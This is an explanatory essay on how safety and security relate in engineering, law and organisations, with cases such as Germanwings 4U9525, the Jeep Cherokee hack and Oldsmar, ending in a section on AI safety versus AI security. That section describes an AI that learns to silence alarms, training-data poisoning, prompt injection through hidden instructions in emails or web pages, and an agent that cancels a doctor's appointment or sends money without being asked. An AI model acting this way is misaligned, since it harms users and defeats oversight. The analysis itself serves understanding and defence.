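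These averages assume that attackers do not choose the kind of attack to suit the defence. If they do, they will use the second kind against the matching programs, and 25 per cent of attacks will get past both. Attackers gain nothing by choosing against the programs with opposite weaknesses, because 5 per cent of attacks of either kind get past both.

### Two sites and one set of defences

Choice matters even more when an attacker can pick the target. Suppose a company has two sites, A worth 10 and B worth 6, and can afford to defend only one. An attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time on an undefended site and 10 per cent of the time on a defended one. The company defends A because it is worth more.

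The company then loses 1 on average from an attack on A (10 per cent of 10) and 4.8 from an attack on B (80 per cent of 6). If half of the attacks fall on each site, the average loss per attack is 2.9. But an attacker who sees the defences at A will go to B, so the expected loss is 4.8.

| Site defended | Expected loss if attacks split evenly | Expected loss if the attacker sees the defence |
|---|---|---|
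| Neither | 6.4 | 8 |
| A | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| B | 4.3 | 8 |

The company was right to defend A rather than B against either kind of attacker. It would be wrong to expect a loss of 2.9, however, because the even split describes attacks before the defence existed. Storms do not move to site B when a company builds a flood wall at site A, so past figures for storms remain useful after the wall is built.

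### Ladkin's case against probability

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer-based systems, rejects any use of probability for attacks. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, he considers software with a flaw that can put it into a dangerous state. In ordinary use the software will occasionally enter that state by chance, and safety engineers can work with the frequency even if they have never found the flaw. Once someone knows how to produce the state on purpose, the frequency depends on that person's motives, skill and access, which can change overnight even if the equipment stays the same. Ladkin asks how an engineer could calculate the probability that an intruder has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something.

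His example is a protective device that cuts off the electricity in a large building when it detects leaking current. In past use, the device has malfunctioned about once a year, a rate considered acceptable in the safety analysis. An intruder then gets in through the building's smart meter and reprograms the device to malfunction. The owner resets it, but the intruder does the same thing again the next day, so the device now malfunctions daily instead of yearly. If each malfunction had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, the building could expect a death about every 27 years instead of every 10,000.

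Ladkin would instead record how far a vulnerability has come towards being usable. He has five levels:

1. Nobody knows of the vulnerability.
2. Somebody knows of it, but nobody has an *exploit*, a working method of using it.
3. An exploit exists, so people can sell it or give it away.
4. There is also a way to get the exploit into this particular system.
5. The exploit is in the system and only has to run.

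Suppose someone has written a program that makes the tank's controller ignore its level sensors. As long as the controller has no network connection and nobody can plug anything into it, the vulnerability stays at level 3. The vulnerability rises to level 4 when the company lets a contractor connect a laptop. Attacks that don't alter the system, such as flooding it with network traffic, need nothing installed, so they are possible from level 3.

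Ladkin combines the level with the hazard's severity, which he takes from the existing safety analysis. He also records whether the attack alters the system and whether a person must trigger it. He treats an attack that runs by itself as the greater threat, because nobody needs access to the system when the attack starts. The resulting measure of risk is *possibility-based*. It shows how few barriers remain but does not predict whether anyone will get past them.

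Engineers can act on this without knowing anything about the contractor's state of mind. They can ban the laptop, which brings the vulnerability back to level 3. But they may not know the true level, since an intelligence agency could keep an exploit secret for years. A manager also can't tell from the scale whether to deal first with a level 4 vulnerability that could injure one worker or a level 2 vulnerability that could destroy the plant.

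Ladkin's division between engineering and social factors is also less sharp than he suggests. Accident rates depend on overtime, training and maintenance budgets, which can change while the equipment stays the same. Unlike an attacker, though, a tired operator does not repeat a mistake every day because it worked. Ladkin's protective device is therefore a better argument than the lovers' quarrel, because it depends on an intruder who reacts to the repair.

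### Probability as a degree of belief

Littlewood and Strigini defend applying probability to attacks by comparing attacks with software faults. Twenty years earlier, people had said that probability could not apply to software, because a program that fails on one input will fail on it every time. That was true of the program, but its users could not know when the next such input would arrive. Similarly, an attacker may know exactly what he is doing, but the plant's owner does not know when the attack will come. Littlewood and Strigini think the owner can express this uncertainty as a probability, meaning the strength of a belief rather than a frequency in a long series of trials.

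They accept that some of these beliefs have much better support than others. There is plenty of data on vandalism by large numbers of amateurs, but almost none on a single attack by a hostile government. Even so, a rough probability can be enough to make a decision. Suppose attackers choose between the two sites without seeing the defence. Defending A is then better than defending B if more than three in eight attacks would be aimed at A. The managers may be confident that the share is above three in eight without knowing exactly what it is.

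Aven's *A unified framework for risk and vulnerability analysis* (2007) uses probability in the same sense for safety and security, as a measure of the assessor's own uncertainty. *Risk versus vulnerability*, a 2010 review of the article, explains that the framework defines risk as the combination of possible consequences and the uncertainty about them. Sources of risk include accidental hazards and malicious threats. Vulnerability is the same combination given a particular source, so analysts can assess what would happen if an intruder got in before they assess whether one will.

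Separating the two questions shows that the guesswork is mainly in how likely an intruder is to reach the tank's controls. Testers might find that an intruder who did so would start a fire one time in four, and the managers might guess that the yearly chance of such an intrusion is 1 in 200. Together these give a 1 in 800 yearly chance of a fire and an expected loss of 62,500 euros a year, slightly more than the 50,000 from accidents. But if the managers' guess is off by a factor of ten, the expected loss could be as low as 6,250 euros or as high as 625,000, and the testers' work does little to narrow that range.

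Aven proposes presenting the uncertainty alongside the estimate and treating the resulting table as a starting point for discussion. This is more honest than giving a single number, though managers still have to choose. In his procedure, analysts also return to the list of sources after proposing protective measures and go through the later steps again. This is useful because analysts of the two sites could then ask where attackers would go once A had its defences, and replace 2.9 with 4.8.

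Ladkin and Aven therefore disagree partly about what a probability is. Ladkin's objection is strong against anyone who treats the chance of an attack as a property of the equipment, like the failure rate of a valve. It is weaker against Aven, who would say that the number describes the analyst's degree of belief. The drawback of Aven's reply is that two competent analysts can give very different numbers for the same plant, and no test of the plant will show which is right.

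### Security as a game with two players

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can model an attacker who reacts. In his chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, Heinz Wipf uses it to classify both safety and security problems by the number of players. A machine running by itself has no players, and a pilot in bad weather is a single player against nature, which does not react to what the pilot does. Wipf counts both as safety problems, and counts a problem as security when there is a second player who has a strategy.

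His example is a rescue helicopter that flies in poor visibility with satellite signals as its only means of navigation. Natural radio noise can interfere with the signals, and so can an attacker, who has three options:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Equipment cost | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out the signal | €1,000 | High |
| Meaconing | Records the signal and rebroadcasts it late | €10,000 | Low |
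| Spoofing | Sends a convincing false signal | €100,000 | Low |

The attacker must also decide how much power to use, because a stronger transmission interferes more but is easier to find. An analyst with only a failure rate for the helicopter's receiver could not account for any of these choices.

Wipf's own game is too simple to guide the pilot. In his table of gains and losses, the attacker wins and the helicopter loses by the same amount whether the pilot climbs, speeds up or does nothing. He acknowledges that the table is incomplete and adds the chance of detection separately. He also wonders why elaborate attacks on such signals had been so rare, and suggests that attackers often need the signals too. When they do, the attacker's gain is no longer simply the victim's loss, and the game needs different figures.

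In a fuller game based on the two-site example, the defence is a team of guards that can move between the sites, and the attacker can learn their habits but not where they will be on a given night. If the guards spend two nights in three at A, chosen at random, and the others at B, the expected loss is about 3.3 from an attack on A and 3.4 from an attack on B. The company has cut its expected loss from 4.8 to 3.4 without hiring anyone, because the attacker no longer has an easy target. If attacks really did split evenly between the sites, keeping the guards at A every night would be better, with an expected loss of 2.9.

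For this calculation, the company must know what the attacker wants. A thief looking for the recipe would not care what the buildings are worth, and might prefer the site with the weaker computers. These figures are also all losses *per attack*. Pieters, Lukszo and colleagues point out in *Reconciling Malicious and Accidental Risk* that game-theoretic analyses do not produce expected frequencies. A company can use such an analysis to place its guards, but to choose between more guards and a new relief valve, it also needs some idea of how often attacks will happen.

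### Controls first, and a limited budget

Leveson avoids the problem by controlling hazards without first estimating how likely they are. Unlike Ladkin, she does not think accidents are much easier to predict than attacks. In 2019, she argued in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that nobody can predict likelihood with any accuracy, because new systems differ from old ones and people change how they use them.

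Leveson gives examples from American defence projects. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of external communications as relatively unlikely. Yet a loss of communication had contributed to an accident in 1994, when American fighter pilots shot down Black Hawks by mistake. In another case, the navy relied on the official assessment to put a vessel into service and ignored an STPA analysis. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine, in circumstances that resembled one of the STPA scenarios. She chose these cases, so they do not show how often official assessments go wrong, but they do show that estimates for accidents can be poor too.

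Leveson suggests using the strength of the available controls for the likelihood side of the risk matrix. Her simplest ranking, from best case to worst, is a cause that designers can eliminate, one that they can reduce or control through design, one that the system or its operators can detect and deal with when it happens, and one that only training and procedures can address. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, likewise uses the effectiveness of countermeasures "as a proxy for probability".

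This works for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones, and Leveson intends it to help managers decide where to invest early in a project. For a NASA study of crewed space exploration, experts scored possible countermeasures for effectiveness, cost and difficulty. The engineers combined these scores with the severity of each hazard to rank hundreds of possible designs. Past failure rates would have been of little use, since nobody had flown such missions.

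But the strength of a control does not indicate how often it will be needed. A roof that could stop any meteorite would be a very strong control, yet chemical plants do not buy such roofs, because meteorites almost never hit a plant. Unless its budget is unlimited, the company has to leave some hazards less well controlled than others, and it cannot sensibly choose which ones without some idea of what is likely to happen.

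Leveson's approach is easiest to defend where one control works against both accidents and attacks. Suppose an overflow pipe for the tank would cost 30,000 euros a year and prevent nearly all of the accidental fires, which have an expected loss of 50,000. The company should buy the pipe whatever the risk of attack, and it gets protection from intruders at no extra cost.

A control that works only against attackers is harder to justify this way. Suppose a stronger login on the controls of a separate reactor would cost 20,000 euros a year and prevent an intruder from causing an explosion that would do 50 million euros of damage. The login pays for itself if the yearly chance of that attack is above 1 in 2,500. The managers only need to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure, but this is still an estimate of likelihood. They also have to revisit their estimates after adding the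 login, because a former employee with a grudge may target the pumps at the loading dock instead. The chance of an attack on the pumps then rises even though the pumps have not changed.

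## What the labels decide in organisations and in law

When the chemical plant's tank catches fire, somebody has to take charge within minutes, long before anyone knows whether the sensor broke or an intruder faked its reading. Under Leveson's definition, the engineers who designed the tank may never need to know which happened. Fire officers, prosecutors and regulators do need to know, because laws and company rules give them different powers depending on the cause. The cause also affects who may read the report on the fire and whether investigators treat the operator on duty as a witness or a suspect.

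### Who takes command at the scene

Belgium's emergency services show what can happen when command depends on the cause of an emergency. Glesner traced the country's emergency rules from the 1960s onwards, using legal texts, interviews with emergency staff, observation of exercises and testimony to a parliamentary inquiry. For decades, fire officers usually led the work at the scene. A royal decree of 2006 kept this arrangement but let the authorities appoint a leader from another service if the emergency concerned that service more. The change attracted little attention until a shooting in Liège in 2011, when the fire commander told a police officer that the police ought to lead, and the officer found himself in charge.

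On 22 March 2016, bombers attacked Brussels airport and the city's metro. A fire alarm brought the airport's firefighters to the scene, but they did not think of terrorism even when they saw the smoke. Leadership later passed to the police, but a fire commander told the inquiry that his service then saw no police leadership in the field and no coordination between the services.

Two months later, the government issued a confidential decree that put the police in charge of operations after a terrorist attack and the federal interior minister in charge of strategy. Another confidential decree, in 2020, gave prosecutors a larger role. The services share one record of the emergency, but prosecutors keep a separate logbook that the other services cannot read.

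These rules have good reasons behind them, since an attacker may still be at large and firefighters can destroy evidence. But Glesner found that the rules also affect emergencies that nobody caused on purpose. In exercises, prosecutors now sit on the strategic committees from the start, in case the event turns out to be malicious. One fire officer said that colleagues feared being sued if they departed from the plan, and talked of bringing their lawyers to the command post. These interviews show that emergency staff are worried, but not that they have handled any fire worse.

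### What staff will report, and to whom

Safety specialists depend on people reporting their own mistakes. If the chemical plant's operator misreads a display but corrects the error in time, nobody else may know, and the display will mislead the next operator too. Operators are more likely to speak up if they trust the company not to punish them and see that it acts on their reports.

American aviation has formalised this trust. Pilots and other staff can report dangerous events to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If the reporter broke a rule, the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the report arrived within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities.

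The scheme therefore excludes deliberate violations. A factory scheme on the same terms would not protect the worker who taped down the switch on his press, because he broke the rule on purpose. Yet the factory badly needs his report, which would show that the guard takes too long to reset. Excluding only malicious acts would protect him, but it would also protect reckless people who meant no harm.

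Security specialists have to consider that a member of staff may be the attacker, so they restrict documents to those who need them, check people's backgrounds and have colleagues watch one another. An employee with a grudge could learn from a well-written accident report, for example, which alarm failed and how long it took anyone to notice.

Glesner studied how these demands meet at the Belgian nuclear research centre. He worked there for up to two days a week over about three years, conducted 20 interviews, and sat in on meetings and security training. He also ran a workshop in which eight employees played safety and security managers. Managers told him the two fields shared a goal and should work as one, but people closer to the daily work described recurring conflicts over information, trust and movement.

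One employee had documents on the proper handling of certain materials that would have helped colleagues, but security rules prevented the employee from sharing them. Another conflict concerned the "four eyes" principle, under which a second competent person must check any risky task. The check catches mistakes, but when it is used for security, colleagues must also watch each other for sabotage, and an employee said that this created "a lot of mistrust". A member of the nuclear safety unit complained that when repairs were urgent, a specialist from an unfamiliar company would not be allowed into the site, even with five guards around him.

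Some of the trouble came from how the centre organised the work. The security unit had installed X-ray detectors, which produce radiation and so needed approval from the nuclear safety unit. The safety unit then discovered that somebody had changed one of the machines without asking. On a new building, the safety and security sides separately advised the project manager on where to put security doors and evacuation doors, but did not meet to compare their advice. Regular meetings could have prevented both problems without anyone changing a definition.

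Glesner argues that meetings cannot remove the deeper conflicts, because safety and security require opposite things. He proposes "tension venues", regular occasions for staff to discuss such conflicts openly and look for a way to live with them. An interviewee described a hospital where a safety inspector wanted a sign warning of radioactive material and a security inspector wanted no sign. Because they were inspecting together, they could agree to put the sign where the public was less likely to see it. Glesner did not test whether tension venues work, and he studied only one centre. The conflict also affected his own research, because he had to sign a confidentiality agreement that kept participants' names and the full interview transcripts out of the thesis. Other researchers therefore cannot check his reading of the interviews.

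### Security rules at small airports

Civil aviation had met similar problems after the attacks of 2001. In *Organizational contradictions between safety and security*, Pettersen and Bjørnskau (2013) examined how people in the industry saw the challenge of combining safety and security. They found that European security rules had changed employees' working conditions in ways that could affect safety. *Safety and Security*, the opening chapter of the book that includes Leveson's chapter, cites their work as evidence that the two practices can conflict, and adds that the effects are often subtle and hard to see in normal operation.

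The strain was easy to see in Norway, where small airports serve remote towns and aircraft crew flying between them could go through security 10 or 12 times in a day. In March 2007, the heads of the country's three main airlines wrote to the airport authorities to complain about excessive checks and the culture among security staff. From the crew's point of view, they were being treated as suspects even though passengers trusted them with their lives.

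The security rules were the same everywhere because an attacker would choose the weakest airport. Under the European system of one-stop security, a passenger checked at one airport can fly on to London and Paris without another check, according to the University of Stavanger's account of Olsvik's doctoral research. Båtsfjord and Berlevåg in the far north therefore had to check people as thoroughly as a large hub. Nobody chooses where an accident happens, so safety rules can vary with local conditions. The size of an airport's fire service, for example, depends on the size of the aircraft that use it. Calling a risk a security matter can thus commit a regulator to uniform rules that would make little sense for accidents.

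The way regulation was done also changed. *Security risk management in Norwegian aviation meets nordic traditions of risk management* compares aviation security with safety in Norway's oil industry, where regulators involve the workforce because participation gives rules legitimacy and builds trust. Aviation security came quickly and from above, and much of it was secret. This secrecy makes it hard for staff to say when a rule has stopped making sense, because they cannot know the reason for it.

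A more recent study, EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, covers the whole industry. Consultants completed it for the European Union's aviation safety agency in September 2025. They concluded that most security measures affect safety indirectly, by complicating work and adding to the pressure on staff. They also identified a measure with a direct effect, the reinforced cockpit door, which had repeatedly played a part when a crew member deliberately locked colleagues out. The public version omits some sections because they contain sensitive information.

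### The cockpit door on Germanwings flight 4U9525

The best-documented case is the crash of a Germanwings Airbus A320 on 24 March 2015, which the BEA, the French air accident investigator, described in its *Final Report* (2016). The plane was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit after it reached its cruising height of 38,000 feet. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet.

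Nearly four minutes later, somebody outside used the keypad to ask to come in. The recorder picked up calls on the cabin telephone, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, in the last two minutes, violent blows on the door. The co-pilot did not respond to any of this or to the air traffic controllers. The aircraft hit a mountainside about ten minutes after it began to descend, killing everyone on board.

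After the attacks of 2001, airlines had fitted doors that could resist bullets and force. The lock's designers had also thought about accidents. A pilot normally had to unlock the door, but if both pilots seemed unconscious, the cabin crew could enter an emergency code. A buzzer sounded for 15 seconds, and if nobody in the cockpit reacted, the door unlocked for five seconds. To keep out a hijacker who had the code, a pilot could move a switch to "lock", which overrode the request and disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could renew the lock as often as necessary.

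The lock therefore left the decision to whoever was conscious in the cockpit. The following table shows what would happen with four combinations of people if the emergency code were entered.

| Person in the cockpit | Person outside | What the lock does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious pilot | Cabin crew | Opens after 15 seconds | Help arrives |
| Loyal pilot | Hijacker | Stays shut when the pilot selects "lock" | Hijacker stays out |
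| Unconscious pilot | Hijacker | Opens after 15 seconds | Hijacker gets in |
| Hostile pilot | Captain | Stays shut when the pilot selects "lock" | Captain stays out |

The first two rows are a good example of coordination between safety and security, because the designers provided for a medical emergency while keeping the protection against hijackers. The third row requires an unlikely coincidence, whereas the fourth can happen when one person is hostile and a colleague needs to use the toilet.

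### Whether a definition would have revealed the danger

An inclusive analysis could have found the case in the fourth row. "Lock" is a command, and STPA requires analysts to ask when each command would be dangerous. Locking the door is dangerous, for example, when only the person outside could save the aircraft. But Leveson's extra question about adversaries concerns people who inject, falsify or intercept information and commands. The co-pilot did none of these things, since he was authorised to use the switch and it worked as intended. Analysts who pictured an adversary as an outsider tampering with the system could have answered the question carefully and still missed him.

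Under a definition based on malice, the crash is a security matter. Security specialists do study hostile insiders, but they had strengthened the door against passengers and regarded the pilots as the people to protect. Under a definition based on the direction of harm, the crash is a safety matter if the pilot is part of the system, but safety specialists traditionally left malice out. In the middle position, two teams would have compared their requirements for the door and found that the emergency code and the switch satisfied both. Under any of these definitions, someone still had to suggest that a pilot could be the danger.

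The inclusive definition would at least have stopped either team from saying that the case belonged to the other, but past events were a better guide than any definition. In November 2013, a Mozambican captain deliberately crashed an airliner in Namibia after his first officer had left the cockpit, killing 33 people. 50SKYSHADES's *Germanwings crash have cockpit doors changed* notes that this crash, unlike the later Germanwings one, did not immediately change policy. American airlines already required a second crew member in the cockpit whenever a pilot left it, so the danger was known, but many airlines elsewhere had not acted on it.

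Even if someone had found the danger, it would have been hard to remove. Days after the crash, the BEA announced in *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* (2015) that it would study the logic of the door lock and the procedures for entering and leaving the cockpit. A year later it recommended no change to the door. According to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016), the BEA argued that no system could prevent threats from both inside and outside the cockpit. A way for people outside to overrule the pilot would also help a hijacker. German working groups considered changes such as unlocking the door from the ground and a "super access code" for crew, but they too advised leaving the lock alone in the short term.

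The first change was an EASA recommendation that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times, which many adopted. However, the rule would give a terrorist employed as cabin crew a routine reason to enter the cockpit. The BEA did not recommend making it compulsory. In 2016 EASA let airlines decide whether to keep the rule based on their own risk assessments, and the Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped it in 2017.

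The BEA instead examined why a man in the co-pilot's condition was flying. He had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if he relapsed. From December 2014 he consulted several doctors, and two weeks before the crash one of them recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. Neither he nor his doctors told the aviation authorities. German rules did not make clear when a danger to the public outweighed a patient's right to confidentiality.

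He also had reasons to keep quiet. The BEA thought he probably feared losing his right to fly. He had no insurance against the loss of future income, and he had borrowed about 41,000 euros for his training. His employer's policy would have paid him a lump sum of about 59,000 euros if he had become permanently unfit.

Several of the BEA's eleven recommendations therefore follow the logic of safety reporting. Support programmes for pilots and measures to soften the consequences of losing a licence are meant to give pilots less reason to hide an illness. Other recommendations concern closer medical evaluation and clearer limits to medical confidentiality, which might make some pilots less willing to see a doctor. Europe later required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before employing them and to give them access to a support programme. Although the co-pilot's act was malicious by most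 definitions, some of the most promising remedies were ones that safety specialists already used for honest mistakes.

### Who investigates

The BEA could make those recommendations only because it kept investigating after the crash had become a criminal matter. Its task is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. When the cockpit recording suggested a deliberate act, European law required the BEA to pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities at once, but let it continue its own work. Within days, prosecutors could establish who had caused the crash. The questions about insurance, medical secrecy and door locks took the BEA a year, and a purely criminal inquiry might not have covered them, since the culprit was dead.

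In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board normally has priority over other federal agencies in investigating an air crash. Under section 1131 of title 49 of the United States Code, the Board must give up this priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, finds that the crash "may have been caused by an intentional criminal act". The Board keeps its authority to continue the safety investigation.

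The test requires an act to be both intentional and criminal, which avoids some of the problems of using either criterion alone. A pilot who skips a checklist to save time acts intentionally, but that would not normally lead to a transfer to the FBI. The word "may" is just as important, because the Attorney General has to decide while the evidence is still incomplete.

An early suspicion can be wrong. When TWA flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people, the FBI spent 16 months investigating a possible bomb or missile alongside the Board, then announced that it had found no evidence of a crime. The Board concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, most likely because of an electrical fault. Congress added the rule about priority the same year. If the FBI had been the only investigator and had stopped once it ruled out a crime, other aircraft would have kept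 flying with the same danger in their tanks.

### A recall for a flaw that needed an attacker

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They reached the car through its entertainment system and disabled the accelerator. Three days after the journalist's article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States.

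A recall is a tool of safety law. The American vehicle safety act requires manufacturers to tell owners about defects that create an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury, and to repair them free of charge. The test is what the defect could do on the road, so the law can cover a weakness that is harmless until somebody exploits it. Fiat Chrysler, however, said that it had found no defect and was acting out of caution, and that unauthorised remote manipulation of a vehicle would be a crime. This position did not prevent a recall, and owners received a USB stick with new software.

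The safety label mattered because the recall required Fiat Chrysler to notify owners and report its progress to the regulator. The company had released a software update about a week earlier, but owners had to find out about it and install it themselves or visit a dealer. If the flaw had only let a thief copy the driver's contacts, the same law would have given the regulator little basis for acting, because no one would have crashed. A law that defined vehicle safety as broadly as Leveson does would cover that loss too, though a regulator of brakes and airbags might not be the best judge of it.

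The two professions' habits also conflicted in this case. Safety law publicises defects so that owners will act, but Fiat Chrysler objected to the researchers' plan to publish technical details that might help criminals. The researchers had warned the company months earlier and left part of the method out of their publication. Without the demonstration, the recall would probably have come later, if at all.

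### The water plant at Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that someone had taken over his screen and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Water plants add small amounts of this chemical, also called lye, to make water less acidic, but it is caustic at high doses. The operator immediately reversed the change, and nobody was hurt. Three days later, the county sheriff announced that a hacker had tried to poison the supply, and federal agencies issued a warning to other water plants.

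In 2023 the former city manager, Al Braithwaite, called the episode a "non-event" and said that investigators had attributed it to the same employee credited with catching it. The FBI said only that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. That is weaker than a finding of operator error, and no public investigation report settles the matter.

For two years, however, people cited Oldsmar as proof that hackers could poison a town. The label also shaped the response. The federal warning dealt mainly with passwords, outdated software and remote access. Some of those weaknesses were real and worth fixing even if nobody had exploited them. Investigators looking into a mistake would have asked why one slip at the keyboard could multiply the dose by 111, and whether the operator should have had to confirm the change on screen.

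An engineer working from the hazard could have recommended a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, which would have worked whether or not there was an attacker. The cause mattered more to the sheriff, because an attacker might have tried the next town's plant that evening, and its operators needed to know.

### Causes that no single organisation controls

Schulman, who studies organisations that run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, heard the head of a large utility say that good safety management ought to take care of security too. He thought this was convenient but untrue. The organisations he studies, such as nuclear power stations and air traffic control centres, succeed by keeping conditions steady. They identify the events that must never happen, then the conditions that could lead to them. Staff watch for early signs, such as too much noise in a control room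 or an operator who has gone silent, and freely tell colleagues in other departments what they notice.

Much of this stops working when someone wants the system to fail. An attacker hides the early signs or sends false ones. On the outward flight that morning, the co-pilot had briefly set the altitude to 100 feet, again while the captain was out of the cockpit. But the aircraft was already descending under instructions, and French controllers' screens did not yet show that setting. A list of the plant's weakest points helps its managers, but would help an intruder just as much. Safe organisations also rely on open exchange between departments, which gives a hostile employee more to learn.

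Schulman's main point is that an organisation has less control over its security than over its safety. A chemical plant can train and discipline its own staff, but it depends on electricity, telephone networks and the internet, which others run. It has no influence over an extremist group in another country, and the police may not tell it what they know. After the bombing of Brussels airport, members of the airport's own crisis team struggled to reach their crisis room because the government was responsible for security at the site. Schulman concludes that a single organisation is unlikely to match in security what the best organisations achieve in safety, and that some weaknesses, such as those of the internet, need regulation on a larger scale.

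He does not want safety and security kept entirely separate. People who are good at noticing small errors and questioning assumptions can help with both, and he thinks that managing both within one framework might stop them from undermining each other. His argument counts against the utility head's assumption that existing safety work was enough, but less against Leveson, whose procedure adds adversaries to the causes engineers consider.

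Supporters of the inclusive view can also answer that a shared analysis does not require a single institution. Leveson's diagrams of control already include managers and regulators, and analysts could add the police and the telephone company. The chemical plant's engineers could study every way the tank might overflow, while the police remained responsible for finding intruders and the safety regulator for inspecting valves. The American rule on air crashes works somewhat like this, since the FBI and the Board can examine the same wreckage for different purposes. The labels "accident" and "attack" would still determine who has which powers, but not which causes the engineers looked for.

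Sharing an analysis is harder than sharing a definition, because somebody has to decide who may read it. The plant could write one study and restrict the pages that explain how to defeat its alarms, much as EASA's consultants produced a public and a confidential version. It could also tell operators in advance which reports will stay with the safety team and when the team would have to call the police. Both measures have drawbacks. An operator may stay silent if the promise of confidentiality has exceptions, and a contractor who cannot read the restricted pages may plug in a laptop without knowing the danger they describe.

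## The dispute over AI safety and AI security

The field now called AI safety grew from the mid-2000s out of a worry that a future AI system far more capable than people might act against human interests even if nobody had attacked it. Lin and colleagues describe how the term then widened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, dealt with accidents in machine learning and treated security as a separate but closely related subject. Later writers used "AI safety" for almost any harm AI might do, including crimes people commit with it. Developers and governments are still deciding what the two terms should cover, and can choose from the same three positions as engineers in older industries.

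### Two definitions based on intent

Lin and colleagues want to keep the terms "AI safety" and "AI security" apart. They define safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, the environment or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. They define security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability.

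Suppose the chemical plant installs an AI system that reads the sensors and advises the operators. The two definitions sort its possible problems as follows:

- The system might learn to keep the alarms quiet instead of keeping the liquid in the tank. Its goals are then *misaligned* with what its developers wanted, which is a safety problem.
- Somebody might *poison* its training data with false examples, so that it overlooks a certain kind of leak. This is a security problem.
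- A supplier's email might contain hidden instructions that the system obeys. This is *prompt injection*, which is also a security problem, although the harm that follows is a safety failure.
- *Misuse* can be either. Lin and colleagues count a user's reliance on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice as misuse in the safety sense. They count an attacker who tricks a chatbot past its filters and has it write malicious code as misuse in the security sense.

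Lin and colleagues expect the distinction to help funders and regulators as well as researchers. A safety rule might require developers to test a model before release, while a security rule might set cybersecurity standards and require a plan for responding to incidents. Separate terms could also make conflicts between safety and security easier to see. For example, training a model on examples of attacks can make it harder to fool but may make it less accurate for ordinary users. They still want mixed teams to manage both kinds of risk through a single process, so in practice they are close to the middle position.

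Prompt injection is harder to classify than the list suggests. It works because the system acts on text that it should ignore, and Lin and colleagues call an overly trusting model a safety weakness. Fixing that weakness is therefore safety work that also stops a security attack.

### Misuse of a model that nobody has attacked

Suppose an intruder asks an ordinary chatbot to write an email to the plant's control room in the name of the sensor's manufacturer, asking the operator to change a setting. The chatbot writes it. The intruder has used the chatbot to attack the plant without attacking the chatbot itself, because the request looked like normal business correspondence and he did not have to trick the chatbot or get past a filter.

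Neither definition clearly covers this case. AI security has not failed, because the model's data, algorithms and operations are intact. AI safety concerns unintended harm, but the intruder intended the harm. The case would fall under safety if "unintended" meant unintended by the developer. But developers do not intend the harm from poisoned data or prompt injection either, so safety would then cover nearly all attacks, and its definition would become inclusive.

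Lin and colleagues' priorities for chatbots place preventing deliberate misuse under security, but avoiding inherently harmful instructions under safety. They also count content filters as safety tools. A developer who used a filter to make the chatbot refuse the intruder's request would therefore be using a safety tool to solve what Lin and colleagues call a security problem.

The definition based on the direction of harm works better for the email. It counts the email as a safety failure for the developer, because the chatbot harmed the world outside it, and as a security failure for the company, because the outside world harmed the plant. Each can therefore tell what it has to fix. However, the developer's safety team would need to know how fraudsters work, which security specialists are more likely to know.

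### Wider meanings of AI safety

The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that governments use, avoids the problem by counting misuse as a safety matter. More than 100 experts wrote the latest edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the report's Office of the Chair. That edition sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Misuse includes deliberate harms such as extortion and cyberattacks.

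The 2025 edition, as Lin and colleagues quote it, counted preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. It defined security much more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code. Under those definitions, stealing a model is a security problem, but using it to write fraudulent emails is a safety problem.

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) go further and place security inside safety. They work at the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. Their paper is about *agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and email. They define safety as preventing or limiting unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial". They define security as protecting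 the agent and its assets against an adversary. This covers the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability, as well as the ability to check who is giving a command and to trace who did what.

Their examples show why agents make an inclusive definition attractive. A user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and it cancels a doctor's appointment because the appointment is not work. Another agent reads a hidden instruction on a web page and sends the user's money to a stranger. Only the second agent was attacked, but both had access to the user's affairs and took an action the user would have forbidden. Requiring agents to ask before cancelling or paying anything would help in both cases.

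Ghosh and colleagues also argue that the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities is no longer enough for agents, because a small weakness in one component can lead to serious harm after several steps. They therefore trace each weakness to the harm a user could suffer. This resembles Leveson's procedure, although she starts from the harm and works back.

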